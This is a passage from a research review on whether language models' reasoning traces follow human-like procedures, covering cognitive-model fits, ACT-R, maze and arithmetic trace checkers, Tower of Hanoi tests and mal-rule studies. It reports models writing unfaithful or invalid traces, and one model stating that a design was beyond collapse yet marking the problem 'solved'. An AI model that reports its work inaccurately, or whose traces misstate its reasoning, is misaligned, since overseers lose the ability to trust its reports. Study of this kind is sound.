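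Arthur tested 120 people on 160 of these problems, with each person seeing 40. Longer problems take longer to read, so Arthur removed the effect of problem length before comparing response times with trace lengths. The remaining correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models. Averaging 25 runs of GPT-OSS-20B at its developer's recommended randomness setting raised its correlation from 0.41 to 0.55. Even the highest single-run correlation, for GPT-OSS-120B, accounts for only about 35% of the variation that a model could explain, given the reliability of the human times.

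DeepSeek-V3, which has no special training in reasoning, also had a correlation of 0.20 when Arthur asked it to think step by step. DeepSeek-R1's was 0.33, but the difference was not statistically reliable, so it is hard to attribute the match to training in reasoning. Arthur also found that people were right 82.5% of the time on problems that R1 solved and 47.8% on those it got wrong. This may be because people and models find the same stories difficult, but ambiguous stories or doubtful official answers would produce the same pattern.

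Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, used a task with no correct answers and controlled its difficulty in advance. In the study, 1,854 people and six models compared pairs of invented social media posts and chose the one more likely to violate a hate speech policy. If only one post contains a serious slur, the choice is easy. If both contain the same slur, the solver has to find another basis for choosing. In those cases, people took about 31% longer, and the models wrote between 51% and 306% more.

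In Davidson's study, the correlation between response time and trace length was only 0.15 to 0.19 for individual decisions. When Davidson averaged the same decisions for each combination of slurs, it rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Averaging removes the differences between people and between posts with the same slurs, so correlations between averages, including the 0.97 across de Varda and colleagues' tasks, provide little information about individual problems.

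Davidson also examined the content of the reasoning summaries that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro provides. The summaries mentioned minor details, such as replies and numbers of likes, more often when both posts contained the same slur, as we would expect if the model used those details to break the tie. A researcher could test this by changing the number of likes and checking whether the decision changed more often in tied cases than in others. Davidson says that the study can't test faithfulness directly.

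The match between people and models does not extend to every task. In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) used invented words that follow Italian spelling patterns. In one experiment, people saw a real word and chose which of two invented words was closer to it in meaning. In the other, they saw an invented word and chose between two real ones. DeepSeek-R1's trace lengths had no reliable relation to response times in either experiment, with or without an instruction to answer as a native speaker. OpenAI's o4-mini had a correlation of 0.28 in one of its four conditions (p = 0.046). Across all eight tests, the chance of at least one such result is about one in three even if no relation exists. But each experiment had only 50 items, so the study could easily have missed correlations as low as the weaker ones in Arthur's study.

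These studies make it likely that trace length follows human difficulty on many reasoning tasks, though less closely than the headline figures suggest. Difficulty is a poor guide to which procedure was used, because problems that are hard with one procedure tend to be hard with others. For example, 52 − 18 needs an adjustment that 58 − 12 doesn't, whether it is solved by decomposition or equal additions, so a longer trace for 52 − 18 would fit either method.

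### Fitting a cognitive model to a language model's choices

Choices can provide more detail than trace length, because a researcher can fit a cognitive model to them and examine its parameters. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues did this in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), using a game that separates gathering evidence from using it. The player has four buttons, each of which shows red or green when pressed. One button is biased and shows red 90% of the time, while the others show red 50% of the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. In each round, up to three buttons may be unavailable, so the player sometimes can't press a favourite again.

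Forty-six people played 100 games each, and language models played a text version. The best possible player is a program that always presses the available button most likely to be biased and names the likeliest one at the end. It wins 67.8% of games, while people won about 61%. To divide this shortfall into two parts, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often a player would have won by naming the likeliest button given the evidence it had gathered. By this measure, people lost 1.5 percentage points through poor choices of which button to press and 5.8 through poor use of the evidence. Language models with extended reasoning lost more through their presses, an average of 5.1 points, than through their use of the evidence, an average of 2.9.

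The fitted model starts from the correct calculation. Each red makes the pressed button 1.8 times as likely to be the biased one relative to any other button (0.9 divided by 0.5). Each green makes it one-fifth as likely (0.1 divided by 0.5). The model adds up the logarithms of these ratios, but it can give some rounds more weight than others:

- Evidence for a button after t rounds, relative to a button the player hasn't pressed: h = Σ wᵤδᵤ, where δᵤ is ln 1.8 for a red and ln 0.2 for a green when the player pressed that button in round u, and 0 otherwise
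- Weight of round u: wᵤ = e^(−β(t − u)) if β is positive, 1 if β is zero, and e^(β(u − 1)) if β is negative
- Probability of naming a button at the end: proportional to b · e^(κh), where b is the player's general preference for that button

Suppose a player presses button A three times and sees red, red and green. With β = 0, all three rounds count equally. The odds that A is biased are multiplied by 1.8 × 1.8 × 0.2, or about 0.65, so the chance falls from 25% to 18%. With β = 1, the last round counts most, and the player behaves as if the chance were 8%. With β = −1, the first round counts most, and the player behaves as if it were 37%. Guiomar and colleagues call players with a positive β forgetful and players with a negative β stubborn.

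The parameter κ controls how strongly the final answer follows the evidence. If the evidence gives one button a 50% chance and each of the other three a one-in-six chance, a player with accurate memory and no preferences names the most likely button 50% of the time when κ = 1 and 75% of the time when κ = 2. When κ = 0, the evidence has no effect on the answer. Another parameter, m, does the same for button presses, and its influence grows as evidence accumulates.

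| Parameter | What it controls | Best possible player | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash, low effort | Gemini 2.5 Flash, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β | whether early or recent evidence counts more | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| κ | how firmly the final answer follows the evidence | 10.5 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| m | how firmly presses follow the evidence | 3.8 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| γ | tendency to repeat the last press | 0.65 | 0.06 | 1.05 | 0.09 |
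| θ | avoidance of unavailable buttons | 55 | 29 | 9 | 8 |

At low effort, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash relied too much on recent evidence, often repeated its last press and strongly preferred button A. At high effort, its memory, final answers and tendency to repeat came close to people's, and it lost only 2.2 points through poor use of the evidence, down from 22.8. But its presses still followed the evidence much less than people's did. The other reasoning models mostly changed in the same direction.

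### How far to trust the parameters

Guiomar and colleagues tested the model on games left out of the fitting. It predicted choices better than a baseline in all 38 cases (36 language-model conditions, people and the best possible player). The baseline used only how often each player chose each button, so beating it shows that the model captures some regularities but not that it would beat another cognitive model. They also simulated games from the fitted models. The simulated losses correlated with the players' actual losses at 0.95 for poor use of evidence and 0.75 for poor presses.

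They also simulated games with known parameter values and recovered those values by fitting the model again, except for β in players whose choices were nearly random. This happens because when κ and m are close to zero, the model multiplies the remembered evidence by a number close to zero, so changing the memory hardly affects its predictions. Good recovery doesn't show that the model is right.

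The best possible player is a useful test case because we know its procedure. It always presses the available button most likely to be biased, so it has no tendency to repeat a press for its own sake. Yet its fitted repetition parameter is 0.65, about ten times the value for people. This is probably because the model makes early presses depend too little on the evidence. The button most likely to be biased is often the one just pressed, so adding a tendency to repeat partly corrects the error. If we knew only the fitted values, we would wrongly conclude that the player had a habit of repeating presses.

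In a small study of GPT-OSS-20B, Guiomar and colleagues also compared the fitted model with internal activations. In one example game, the evidence first favoured button C and then, from about round 11, button A. At high effort, the activations moved from the pattern typical of choosing C to the one typical of choosing A, with a short delay. At low effort, they stayed near the pattern for C. The fitted model had predicted both results. But this was a single game, and the researchers took the activations from the last five tokens of the trace in each round, when GPT-OSS-20B may already have written down its choice. They describe the evidence as correlational.

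They did not score the traces against the fitted model, but their method suggests a way to do so. If a language model wrote in its trace that it had weighed every press equally, but its choices over hundreds of games gave a strongly negative β, we would have reason to doubt the trace. This check could expose a false claim about how a language model uses evidence, but it couldn't confirm a detailed trace, because many procedures can weigh all the evidence equally.

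### Fitted models that fail to reproduce behaviour

A fitted model can also predict a language model's next choice very well without being able to reproduce its behaviour. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play an employee who chooses on each of 150 trials whether to work or shirk. The employer, a program that adapted to the player, chose whether to inspect. The researchers compared several explanations of the players' choices. In reinforcement learning, a player repeats what has paid off. In fictitious play, a player tracks what the opponent tends to do. In influence play, a player also considers how its own choices will change the opponent's.

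Reinforcement learning won the comparison for DeepSeek's chat model and for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Sohail and colleagues then let the winning models play on their own, learning from their own simulated choices instead of the language models' real ones:

| Player | Winning model | Worked, actual | Worked, simulated | Switched choice, actual | Switched choice, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | influence play | 34% | 35% | 46% | 48% |
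| DeepSeek | reinforcement learning | 1% | 66% | 0.4% | 7% |
| GPT-4.1 | reinforcement learning | 5% | 59% | 4% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | influence play | 34% | 32% | 53% | 43% |

DeepSeek shirked on almost every trial, so any model that is given its previous choices and predicts more of the same will be right almost every time. Unlike DeepSeek, which never learned to work more, the reinforcement learning model gradually did so when it had to build on its own choices, presumably because its occasional decisions to work were rewarded. None of the candidate models described a player that always makes the same choice.

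GPT-5's case is less extreme, because influence play reproduced how often GPT-5 worked and how much it earned, but not how often it switched. For people, influence play reproduced all three, and its parameters were related to behaviour in the expected ways. For example, people who paid more attention to their influence on the opponent switched more. Sohail and colleagues could not test these relationships properly for language models, because different runs of the same model behaved too much alike.

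In another condition, the language models had to write down a prediction of the employer's choice before making their own choice. All three models tested with and without this step earned more points with it, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's predictions were right less often than chance. The gain in points is therefore not evidence that the predictions were sound.

Sohail and colleagues also used a version of rock-paper-scissors to test whether players could adapt to opponents that think further ahead. They compared several models of strategic thinking, and one called CHASE won for people but not for GPT-5. Before the penalty for its extra complexity, CHASE fitted GPT-5's choices as well as the winning model did, so the researchers used it to estimate what both GPT-5 and people believed about their opponents. This puts the two sets of estimates on a common scale. However, CHASE lost the comparison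 for GPT-5, and a rival model with a different account of GPT-5's beliefs fitted its choices equally well.

Cognitive models can also describe what a language model tends to favour, without specifying how it reaches an answer. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of polite speech in which a speaker weighs being informative, being kind and appearing to be a certain sort of person. People who want to be both honest and kind about a terrible cake, for example, often call it something like "not amazing". Murthy and colleagues gave language models the same situations and estimated the three weights from their answers. When the models did some reasoning before answering, they put more weight on being informative than on being kind.

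On held-out answers, the fitted weights had a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights, another easy baseline to beat. Even a very close fit would describe only the balance between the goals. A model could produce the same balance by weighing the goals one by one or by repeating a phrase that often follows such questions.

### Comparing traces with think-aloud protocols

The studies so far mostly don't analyse the text of the trace. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* does so on a large scale, using a list of 28 elements from cognitive science. Some are operations, such as verifying a step, working backwards from the goal and backtracking after an error. Others are ways of organising knowledge, such as by cause or time, and forms of self-monitoring, such as recognising what one doesn't know.

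The researchers collected 192,709 traces from text, audio and image problems. About 170,000 came from 16 text models. The 18,000 image traces came from a collection whose creators had selected and rewritten them, partly using language models, so they were not raw output. The researchers left out commercial models such as Gemini because they considered the summaries these models show too far removed from the original reasoning. The same concern applies to Davidson's analysis of Gemini's summaries.

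For comparison, 18 people solved some of the same text problems while thinking aloud, producing 54 protocols. They could search the web and take notes as long as they said what they were doing. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then marked the passages in the traces that showed each element, following instructions the researchers had refined with human annotators. Another program recorded which elements followed, contained or overlapped with which others, so the researchers could compare the structure of successful traces with the structure that models usually produce.

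People's protocols contained more abstraction and thinking about concepts, while the models relied more on reasoning forward one step at a time. On open-ended problems, the models used a narrower range of reasoning elements, although a wider range was associated with success. Prompting models to follow the structures typical of successful traces improved performance on complex problems by up to 66.7%.

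The comparison with people is tentative because the researchers describe the 54 protocols as qualitative reference points, not a full human benchmark. A person who is talking may also leave out routine steps that a model has learned to write down. The improvement from prompting is stronger evidence because it comes from an intervention, but it shows that certain kinds of text are useful, and a trace can be useful without being faithful.

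The main difficulty in checking a trace against a process model is that the 28 elements are too general. A trace showing subtraction by decomposition and one showing equal additions would both count as working step by step and dividing the problem into parts. The labels also describe what a passage looks like, so if a model writes "let me check this" and repeats its previous line, an annotator may mark verification even though nothing in the model depended on the check.

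### Joining language models to ACT-R and Soar

Some researchers connect language models directly to cognitive architectures, usually to improve the language model or to make the architecture easier to use. Wu, Oltramari and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-ACTR*, start with an ACT-R model of how people make decisions about a production line, such as where to save time or staff costs. Wu, Oltramari and colleagues, in *Cognitive LLMs*, describe how they transfer its knowledge to a language model:

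1. They write the facts and rules for the task in ACT-R and set parameters such as the learning rate.
2. They run the ACT-R model many times, with its usual random noise, and record the decisions and the reasoning that led to them.
3. They convert these records into vectors, which are lists of numbers that a neural network can process.
4. They feed the vectors into small trainable layers added to the language model, and train it to predict decisions.

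ACT-R models are appealing partly because they can produce thousands of decision records at far lower cost than people can. After the training, the language model represented human decision-making better than one that used only a chain of thought.

The evaluation of LLM-ACTR measured how well the language model predicted decisions. LLM-ACTR uses a detailed record of ACT-R's steps to train the language model, whereas the proposal would use such a record to check what the model writes. The language model could learn from the vectors which decision is likely without carrying out the steps that produced them. Suppose we trained a model on records of ACT-R subtracting by decomposition and it then predicted the answers better. It might have learned to borrow, or only which answers tend to go with which digits. A trace written by the trained model would therefore need the same checks as any other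 trace.

Language models can also write cognitive models. Xie et al. and Prystawski et al. had them write candidate theories of people's choices as programs, and a researcher could ask for an ACT-R or Soar model in the same way. We could judge the code by whether it runs, stays within the architecture's limits and predicts how long people take and what errors they make. If the code passed, the language model would have shown that it can describe in great detail how people subtract, but it might subtract by a different method itself.

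No published study appears to score a language model's trace step by step against a run of an ACT-R or Soar model, though one would be easy to miss because relevant work is scattered across psychology, education and computer science. Hu and Wang's comparison of sums with and without a carry is among the closest work, because carrying is a single step that process models of arithmetic also contain. But they counted the tokens in each trace and did not check whether the carry was there, whether it was in the right place or whether the answer depended on it.

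## Experiments in which the correct procedure is known by construction

A written step, such as a carry, is much easier to check if the experimenter chose the procedure. One program can generate problems with step-by-step solutions, and another can compare a language model's trace with those steps line by line, so nobody has to interpret loosely worded English. These experiments show how often valid traces and correct answers occur together, and how much a model's accuracy depends on learning from traces that make sense. They also show how far ordinary programs can supply reference procedures without ACT-R or Soar.

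### Search traces in mazes

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The models had no earlier training, so they learned only from the researchers' examples. Each example contained a maze, a record of a search through it and a path from start to goal.

The search records came from A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. A* keeps an open list of squares it has found but not yet explored from, and a closed list of squares it has finished with. For each square, it adds the number of steps taken from the start to an estimate of the steps remaining, which here is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. It repeatedly moves the open square with the lowest total to the closed list and adds that square's free neighbours to the open list, until the goal is on the closed list.

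Each operation becomes one line of the trace. If the start is at column 1, row 3 and the goal is at column 2, row 5, a trace could begin like this:

| Line of the trace | Meaning |
|---|---|
| create 1 3 c0 c3 | put the start on the open list: 0 steps taken, at least 3 to go |
| close 1 3 c0 c3 | explore from the start |
| create 1 4 c1 c2 | add the square above: 1 step taken, at least 2 to go |
| create 2 3 c1 c2 | add the square to the right: 1 step taken, at least 2 to go |
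| close 1 4 c1 c2 | explore from the square above the start |

The verifier reads the trace in order and updates its own copies of the two lists. It rejects the trace if a line is malformed, if a "create" line names a wall or a square that isn't next to the last closed one, or if a "close" line names a square that isn't on the open list. If the next line in the example above were "close 2 4 c2 c1", the trace would fail, because no earlier line created that square. The trace also has to reach the goal, and the path it implies has to match the model's answer.

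The researchers don't count it as an error when a trace closes a square that lacks the lowest total, although choosing the lowest total is what distinguishes A* from searches in other orders. A valid trace is therefore a legal search that leads to the model's answer, but not necessarily the search A* would have made. A check against a process model would have to be stricter, because much of what such a model describes is how the next step is chosen.

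The researchers then trained other models on swapped traces, in which each maze came with the search record of an unrelated maze but its own correct path. Finally, they gave all the models further training by reinforcement learning. The table shows the results on new mazes of the kind each model had trained on:

| Mazes | Training traces | Correct paths | Valid traces among these | Correct paths after reinforcement learning | Valid traces among these |
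|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| without loops | correct | 79.9% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 98.2% |
| without loops | swapped | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| with loops | correct | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| with loops | swapped | 89.1% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

Models trained on correct traces usually wrote valid traces when they found a correct path, but did so less often on harder problems. In a separate test, Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on mazes whose A* traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, 87.9% of the model's correct paths came with a valid trace. On mazes whose A* traces had 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, the model found a correct path 16.2% of the time, and 51.8% of those paths came with a valid trace.

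The swapped traces plainly helped, since a model that learned from mazes and paths alone solved only 10.0% of the mazes without loops. The benefit can't have come from a record of searching the right maze. It may have come from the extra computation a model can do while writing, as in the earlier experiment with strings of dots. When the researchers swapped only some of the traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the share of swapped traces rose. They suggest that the consistency of the traces matters more than their correctness.

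Read literally, a swapped trace describes a search of a maze the model wasn't given, so it can't be a faithful account of how the model found its path. Even a valid trace may be unfaithful, because the model could have found the path some other way and written out a legal search as well.

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy in the mazes with loops but roughly halved the share of valid traces, while validity stayed high in the mazes without loops. Rewarding correct answers can make traces less valid, but it doesn't always. This is a concern for larger reasoning models because, as Puduppully and colleagues point out, prominent published methods for training them mainly reward the answer and not the steps.

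The maze experiments also provide evidence about whether trace length matches problem difficulty. For a model trained on mazes without loops, the rank correlation between the lengths of its traces and A*'s traces was 0.98 on mazes without loops and 0.02 on mazes with loops. The model solved none of the mazes with loops, so the low correlation may mean only that a failing model writes traces of arbitrary length. The high correlation shows that a model can learn to write longer traces for harder problems from examples that follow this pattern.

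### School mathematics with a stored solution

The iGSM problems are closer to the arithmetic that psychologists have modelled. Puduppully and colleagues give an example with these facts:

- Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is a part of the gut).
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea.
- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees.
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.

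The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. iGSM keeps numbers small by replacing every result with its remainder after division by 23.

| Quantity | Depends on | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| w, ilea per manatee | nothing, the problem states it | 18 |
| A, manatees per salt marsh | w | 3 + 18 = 21 |
| Q, salivary glands per manatee | A | 21 |
| m, organs per manatee | Q and w | 21 + 18 = 39, which leaves 16 |
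| z, organs per salt marsh | A and m | 21 × 16 = 336, which leaves 14 |

The first two columns describe the dependency graph, a diagram with arrows to each quantity from the quantities needed to calculate it. The solver has to work out that m and z are needed, although the problem never mentions them directly, and has to leave out the walruses.

The checking program applies four tests. Each symbol must be defined before a step uses it. Each step must use exactly the quantities that the graph prescribes. The arithmetic must be right, and the last step must define the quantity in the question. Writing 21 × 16 = 15 fails the arithmetic test. Writing m = A + w, with A in place of Q, fails the second test. Checking only the arithmetic and the final answer would miss this error, because A and Q are both 21 and the answer is still 14.

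The program can also accept a trace that leads to a wrong answer, because it checks which quantities a step combines but not how. For example, a trace with m = Q × w would pass, although it would give 10 for the organs per manatee and 3 for the final answer.

Puduppully and colleagues trained their models on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on longer ones. The model trained on correct traces gave these results:

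| Operations | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

On problems with 23 operations, 750 correct answers came with invalid traces. The program couldn't parse 352 of these traces, and another 377 had a step with the wrong inputs. None was invalid because of an arithmetic error. As in the mazes, a correct answer is weaker evidence of a valid trace when the problem is harder than those in training.

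Models trained on swapped traces still correctly answered 82% of problems within their training range. This resembles the maze result but is much weaker, because a model trained to give only the answer, with no trace, scored 88%. The models trained on swapped traces solved nearly every problem with up to four operations but only 20% of those with fifteen. They seem to have solved the short problems internally and gained nothing from the irrelevant text. It is unclear why irrelevant traces help so much in mazes but not here.

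Mild shuffling left accuracy intact, but most of the text still made sense. The researchers scrambled only the opening sentences of each training trace, leaving the rest as an ordinary derivation. At the mildest setting, they scrambled about a fifth of the tokens. No trace passed the check, because one unreadable block fails the whole trace. With more scrambling, accuracy on problems with 15 operations fell from 98.5% to 74.9%, then to 42.9% and finally to almost nothing. A model without traces scored 24.7%. The readable steps therefore seem to help on longer problems, though a few can be missing without harm.

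Earlier researchers noticed that models trained on iGSM calculate only the quantities a question needs, and took this as evidence that the models plan. Puduppully and colleagues point out that the training traces never contained an unnecessary step. In another experiment, they trained a model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem. Only 40% of its own traces on 15-operation problems were free of unnecessary steps, down from 99.9% with the original training traces.

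They also kept the text of a problem and changed the question to ask for an earlier quantity, such as the number of salivary glands. The original model sometimes kept working towards the old target. On problems with 20 operations, the share of correct answers with an unnecessary step rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in a version with more irrelevant facts. Puduppully and colleagues conclude that the short solutions reflect how the questions are posed. That seems too strong, since over 90% of the traces still left out everything the new question didn't need. But the experiment shows how a researcher could mistake a habit from training for a goal-directed strategy, particularly when comparing traces with a process model that sets goals.

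These results concern validity, not faithfulness. Puduppully and colleagues say the results can't be applied directly to the most capable systems, because the problems were artificial and the models were small, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Valmeekam and colleagues also trained an existing model with 8 billion parameters on maze traces and found largely the same pattern. They warn that this result is harder to interpret because the model's earlier training is unknown.

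### The Tower of Hanoi as a test of language models

Researchers can check solutions to the Tower of Hanoi without training a model on special traces, because a simulator can check whether each move is legal. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used this puzzle and three others in *The Illusion of Thinking* to test the reasoning models of early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. They asked for a complete list of moves and accepted any legal sequence that reached the goal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost always right with five disks, which take at least 31 moves. The models began to fail at about eight disks, which take at least 255 moves.

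They also ran the simulator on the attempted solutions within Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces. With up to four disks, correct attempts tended to come early, and the model then went on to write wrong ones. With five to seven disks, the attempts improved slightly as the trace continued. With eight or more, almost all attempts were wrong. The models began to write shorter traces near the point of failure. Giving them the algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models may face a fundamental barrier to general reasoning.

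However, a model could fail abruptly just by making occasional slips. If it gets each move right 99% of the time, its chance of completing the shortest solution is 73% with five disks (0.99³¹), 8% with eight (0.99²⁵⁵) and practically zero with ten. This could also explain why the algorithm didn't help, since a model that already knows the method can still slip when carrying it out. Still, a constant error rate doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but made its first mistake within 50 moves with twelve.

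*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of test on nine puzzles with six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy again fell sharply once the puzzles passed a certain size, often by more than 50%. The researchers expected genuine algorithmic reasoning to fail gradually, so they took the abrupt failures as a sign of pattern matching. But the same formula for accumulating errors, which the paper includes, predicts that a model following the algorithm with rare mistakes would also fail abruptly.

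### Objections to the puzzle results

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), written mostly by the language model Claude Opus, is the best-known reply to Shojaee and colleagues. One of its objections was that the answers were too long for the models to write out. At about 10 tokens per move, the solution for 15 disks takes over 300,000 tokens, and the models could write at most 64,000 to 100,000. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens. A revised version accepts that the models failed well below their limits and argues that they chose to stop early. One model cut its list of moves short, writing that this was "to avoid making this too long".

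Lawsen also asked models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, though there were few trials. This shows that they could state the method, but not that they could carry it out. The program is also a standard textbook exercise that they had probably seen many times in training.

The objection about solvability was correct. In one of the other puzzles, pairs of people have to cross a river under certain restrictions, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues had counted every answer to these versions as a failure.

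Lawsen later described the comment as a joke filled with errors, according to The Decoder. timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) quotes Lawsen as saying it was meant as "obvious satire". Some writers had already treated it as a serious rebuttal. Anyone can check the point about the river puzzle, so the comment's origin doesn't affect it.

Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, criticised the study in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. Chan says that people who interpret such tests often overlook mundane explanations in favour of the hypothesis they set out to test. The Decoder quotes Chan's suggestion that models write less on very large puzzles because they recognise that listing thousands of moves is a poor approach. That could explain the shorter traces on the largest puzzles, but it less easily explains the failures at eight disks.

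*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for a long answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 made one move at a time through a tool that blocked illegal moves and showed the new position. They failed with even fewer disks than before, often because they got stuck in loops. The researchers ran each test only once, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but answer length can't fully explain the failures.

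### Newer models

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, located the errors more precisely. They put the best strategy in the prompt and asked for each move in a separate call, showing the model only the current position. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini got no move wrong more than 8% of the time. In a puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers, most moves were easy, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 each got a few wrong more than half the time on larger boards. The hard moves differed from model to model.

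This is useful evidence for the proposal because a process model also predicts where errors should occur. People using recursive subgoaling, for example, slow down on the moves that need the most planning. But o4-mini's low error rates don't show that it uses another method. Pushkin and Abbé told it which strategy to use, and they removed most of the need for memory by showing it the current position each time.

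There appear to be no published Tower of Hanoi results for the strongest models of late 2026, and the puzzle sizes at which older models failed are a poor guide to where these would fail. Even with new results, a simulator could not show which procedure a model used, because it checks only the moves.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, gave 12 models engineering problems about loaded beams and spinning disks, some with deliberately impossible designs. Two independent calculations established whether each design was physically possible. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs and none of the 70 possible ones. The earlier Claude Opus 5 solved all 20 possible beams in the main set but rejected only one of the 20 impossible ones.

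Opus 5 calculated the limits accurately in separate questions, but in one reply it wrote that the load was beyond the point of collapse, gave a value for the bending that would remain afterwards and marked the problem "solved". Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash together accepted 74 impossible designs in replies of this kind, and 27 of those replies stated the violation or printed a limit below the load or speed. The label "solved" was ambiguous for the beams, because three of the four requested quantities still had correct values. But Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected every impossible design in a later set when Yang and Wang asked only whether it was feasible. A model can therefore write a correct finding and still give an answer that doesn't follow from it. To catch this, a checker has to compare the conclusion with the steps before it as well as check each calculation.

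### Models asked to follow a wrong procedure

A correct method is a weak test of procedure because many methods lead to the same answer. *MALRULELIB* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) makes it possible to test wrong methods on a large scale. It encodes 101 mal-rules from research on mathematics education as programs, in the tradition of BUGGY. For each of 498 problem types, it can generate a correct solution and a pupil's wrong one, both step by step. For 408 − 384, a pupil who borrows without reducing the next digit works out 8 − 4 = 4, 10 − 8 = 2 and 4 − 3 = 1, and answers 124 instead of 24.

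Chen and colleagues tested nine language models with 4 to 120 billion parameters. In one task, the model read a description of a mal-rule and had to apply it. In the others, it saw one wrong solution and had to predict the same pupil's answer to a different type of problem:

| Task | Average of nine models | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| solve the problem correctly | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| apply a mal-rule described in words | 32.3% | 48.8% |
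| predict the pupil's next answer from one wrong answer | 40.5% | 56.9% |
| predict it from one wrong answer and the pupil's steps | 46.5% | 60.9% |

The second row is close to the test suggested earlier, in which a researcher tells a model to take the smaller digit from the larger and looks at its answer. The models often failed to carry out a wrong procedure even when given a description of it. Chen and colleagues suggest that training pushes models towards correct answers and that a short description doesn't specify the procedure fully enough. The scores may also be too low. A model as strong as gpt-oss-120b should solve more than 65% of school problems, so some problems may be ambiguous or the marking program may be too strict.

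Most models did better when they were shown the pupil's steps, probably in part because a single wrong answer can fit several mal-rules, as 45 does for 52 − 17. A model that inferred the wrong rule would make a reasonable prediction and still be marked wrong.

In these tests, Chen and colleagues marked only the final answers. They gave the models the step-by-step wrong solutions as clues but didn't compare them with the models' own traces. The library already contains what such a comparison would need: a known wrong procedure, its intermediate steps and a distinctive answer. The comparison could show whether a model that reaches the mal-rule's answer also writes the mal-rule's steps, but not whether those steps produced the answer.

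### Simulated pupils who know too much

Teachers in training sometimes practise on language models that play pupils. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied how well these simulated pupils stay within their assigned knowledge. One of them, Raphael, always takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column, and so has answered 325 − 74 with 351. Under the instructions, Raphael doesn't understand borrowing and can't learn it during the conversation.

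When a teacher asked how many apples would be left after taking 30 from 325, the simulated Raphael gave the correct answer, 295, but the mal-rule gives 315. Xu and colleagues call such lapses competence leakage. In another conversation, Raphael suggested that the mistake was always taking the smaller digit from the larger. This accurately describes the assigned mal-rule, but the rule was in the model's instructions, so the model could describe it without having used it. An accurate account of a procedure is therefore weak evidence that the model followed it if the model could have read the procedure elsewhere.

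The researchers analysed 130 conversations, each chosen because people had found at least one departure from the assigned profile. In the subtraction conversations, two thirds of the departures showed too much mathematical knowledge, and another 12.4% showed too much awareness of the error. These figures don't measure how often simulated pupils depart from their profiles overall, because the sample excluded conversations without a departure.

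They also took cases in which GPT-5.3-chat had shown too much competence and put the same question to five model configurations. On the subtraction cases, GPT-5.3-chat broke the profile again 61.7% of the time when given the question alone and 88.3% of the time when given the preceding conversation too. More capable models generally did better, though part of their advantage may be because the researchers chose cases that GPT-5.3-chat had failed. More reasoning didn't reliably help. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 did slightly better on single questions and slightly worse in conversations. Language models judged most of the replies, and people who reviewed about 200 of these judgements agreed with 81% of them.

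Given these results, a researcher who assigns a procedure to a model needs evidence that the model followed it on the particular problem whose trace is being examined. The instruction alone doesn't ensure that the model uses the procedure, and a model that follows it on one question may abandon it later in the conversation.

### What an ACT-R or Soar generator would add

A*, the iGSM generator and MalruleLib each supply exact steps without any theory of human memory. An ACT-R model could replace them as the source of problems and traces, and would add errors that vary from one attempt to the next. For example, an ACT-R pupil who normally subtracts correctly might fail to remember 12 − 8 on one attempt at 52 − 18 and succeed on the next, whereas a MalruleLib pupil with a given mal-rule makes the same mistake on that problem every time.

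ACT-R can also predict how often this happens. If the activation of each number fact is 1 above the retrieval threshold and the noise is 0.4, each retrieval succeeds 92% of the time. In a problem with three independent retrievals, all three succeed 79% of the time. If practice raises the activation by another 1, that rises to 98%. A trace checker based on such a generator would have to calculate how probable the model's sequence of steps and errors is, given the amount of practice, rather than simply accept or reject each step.

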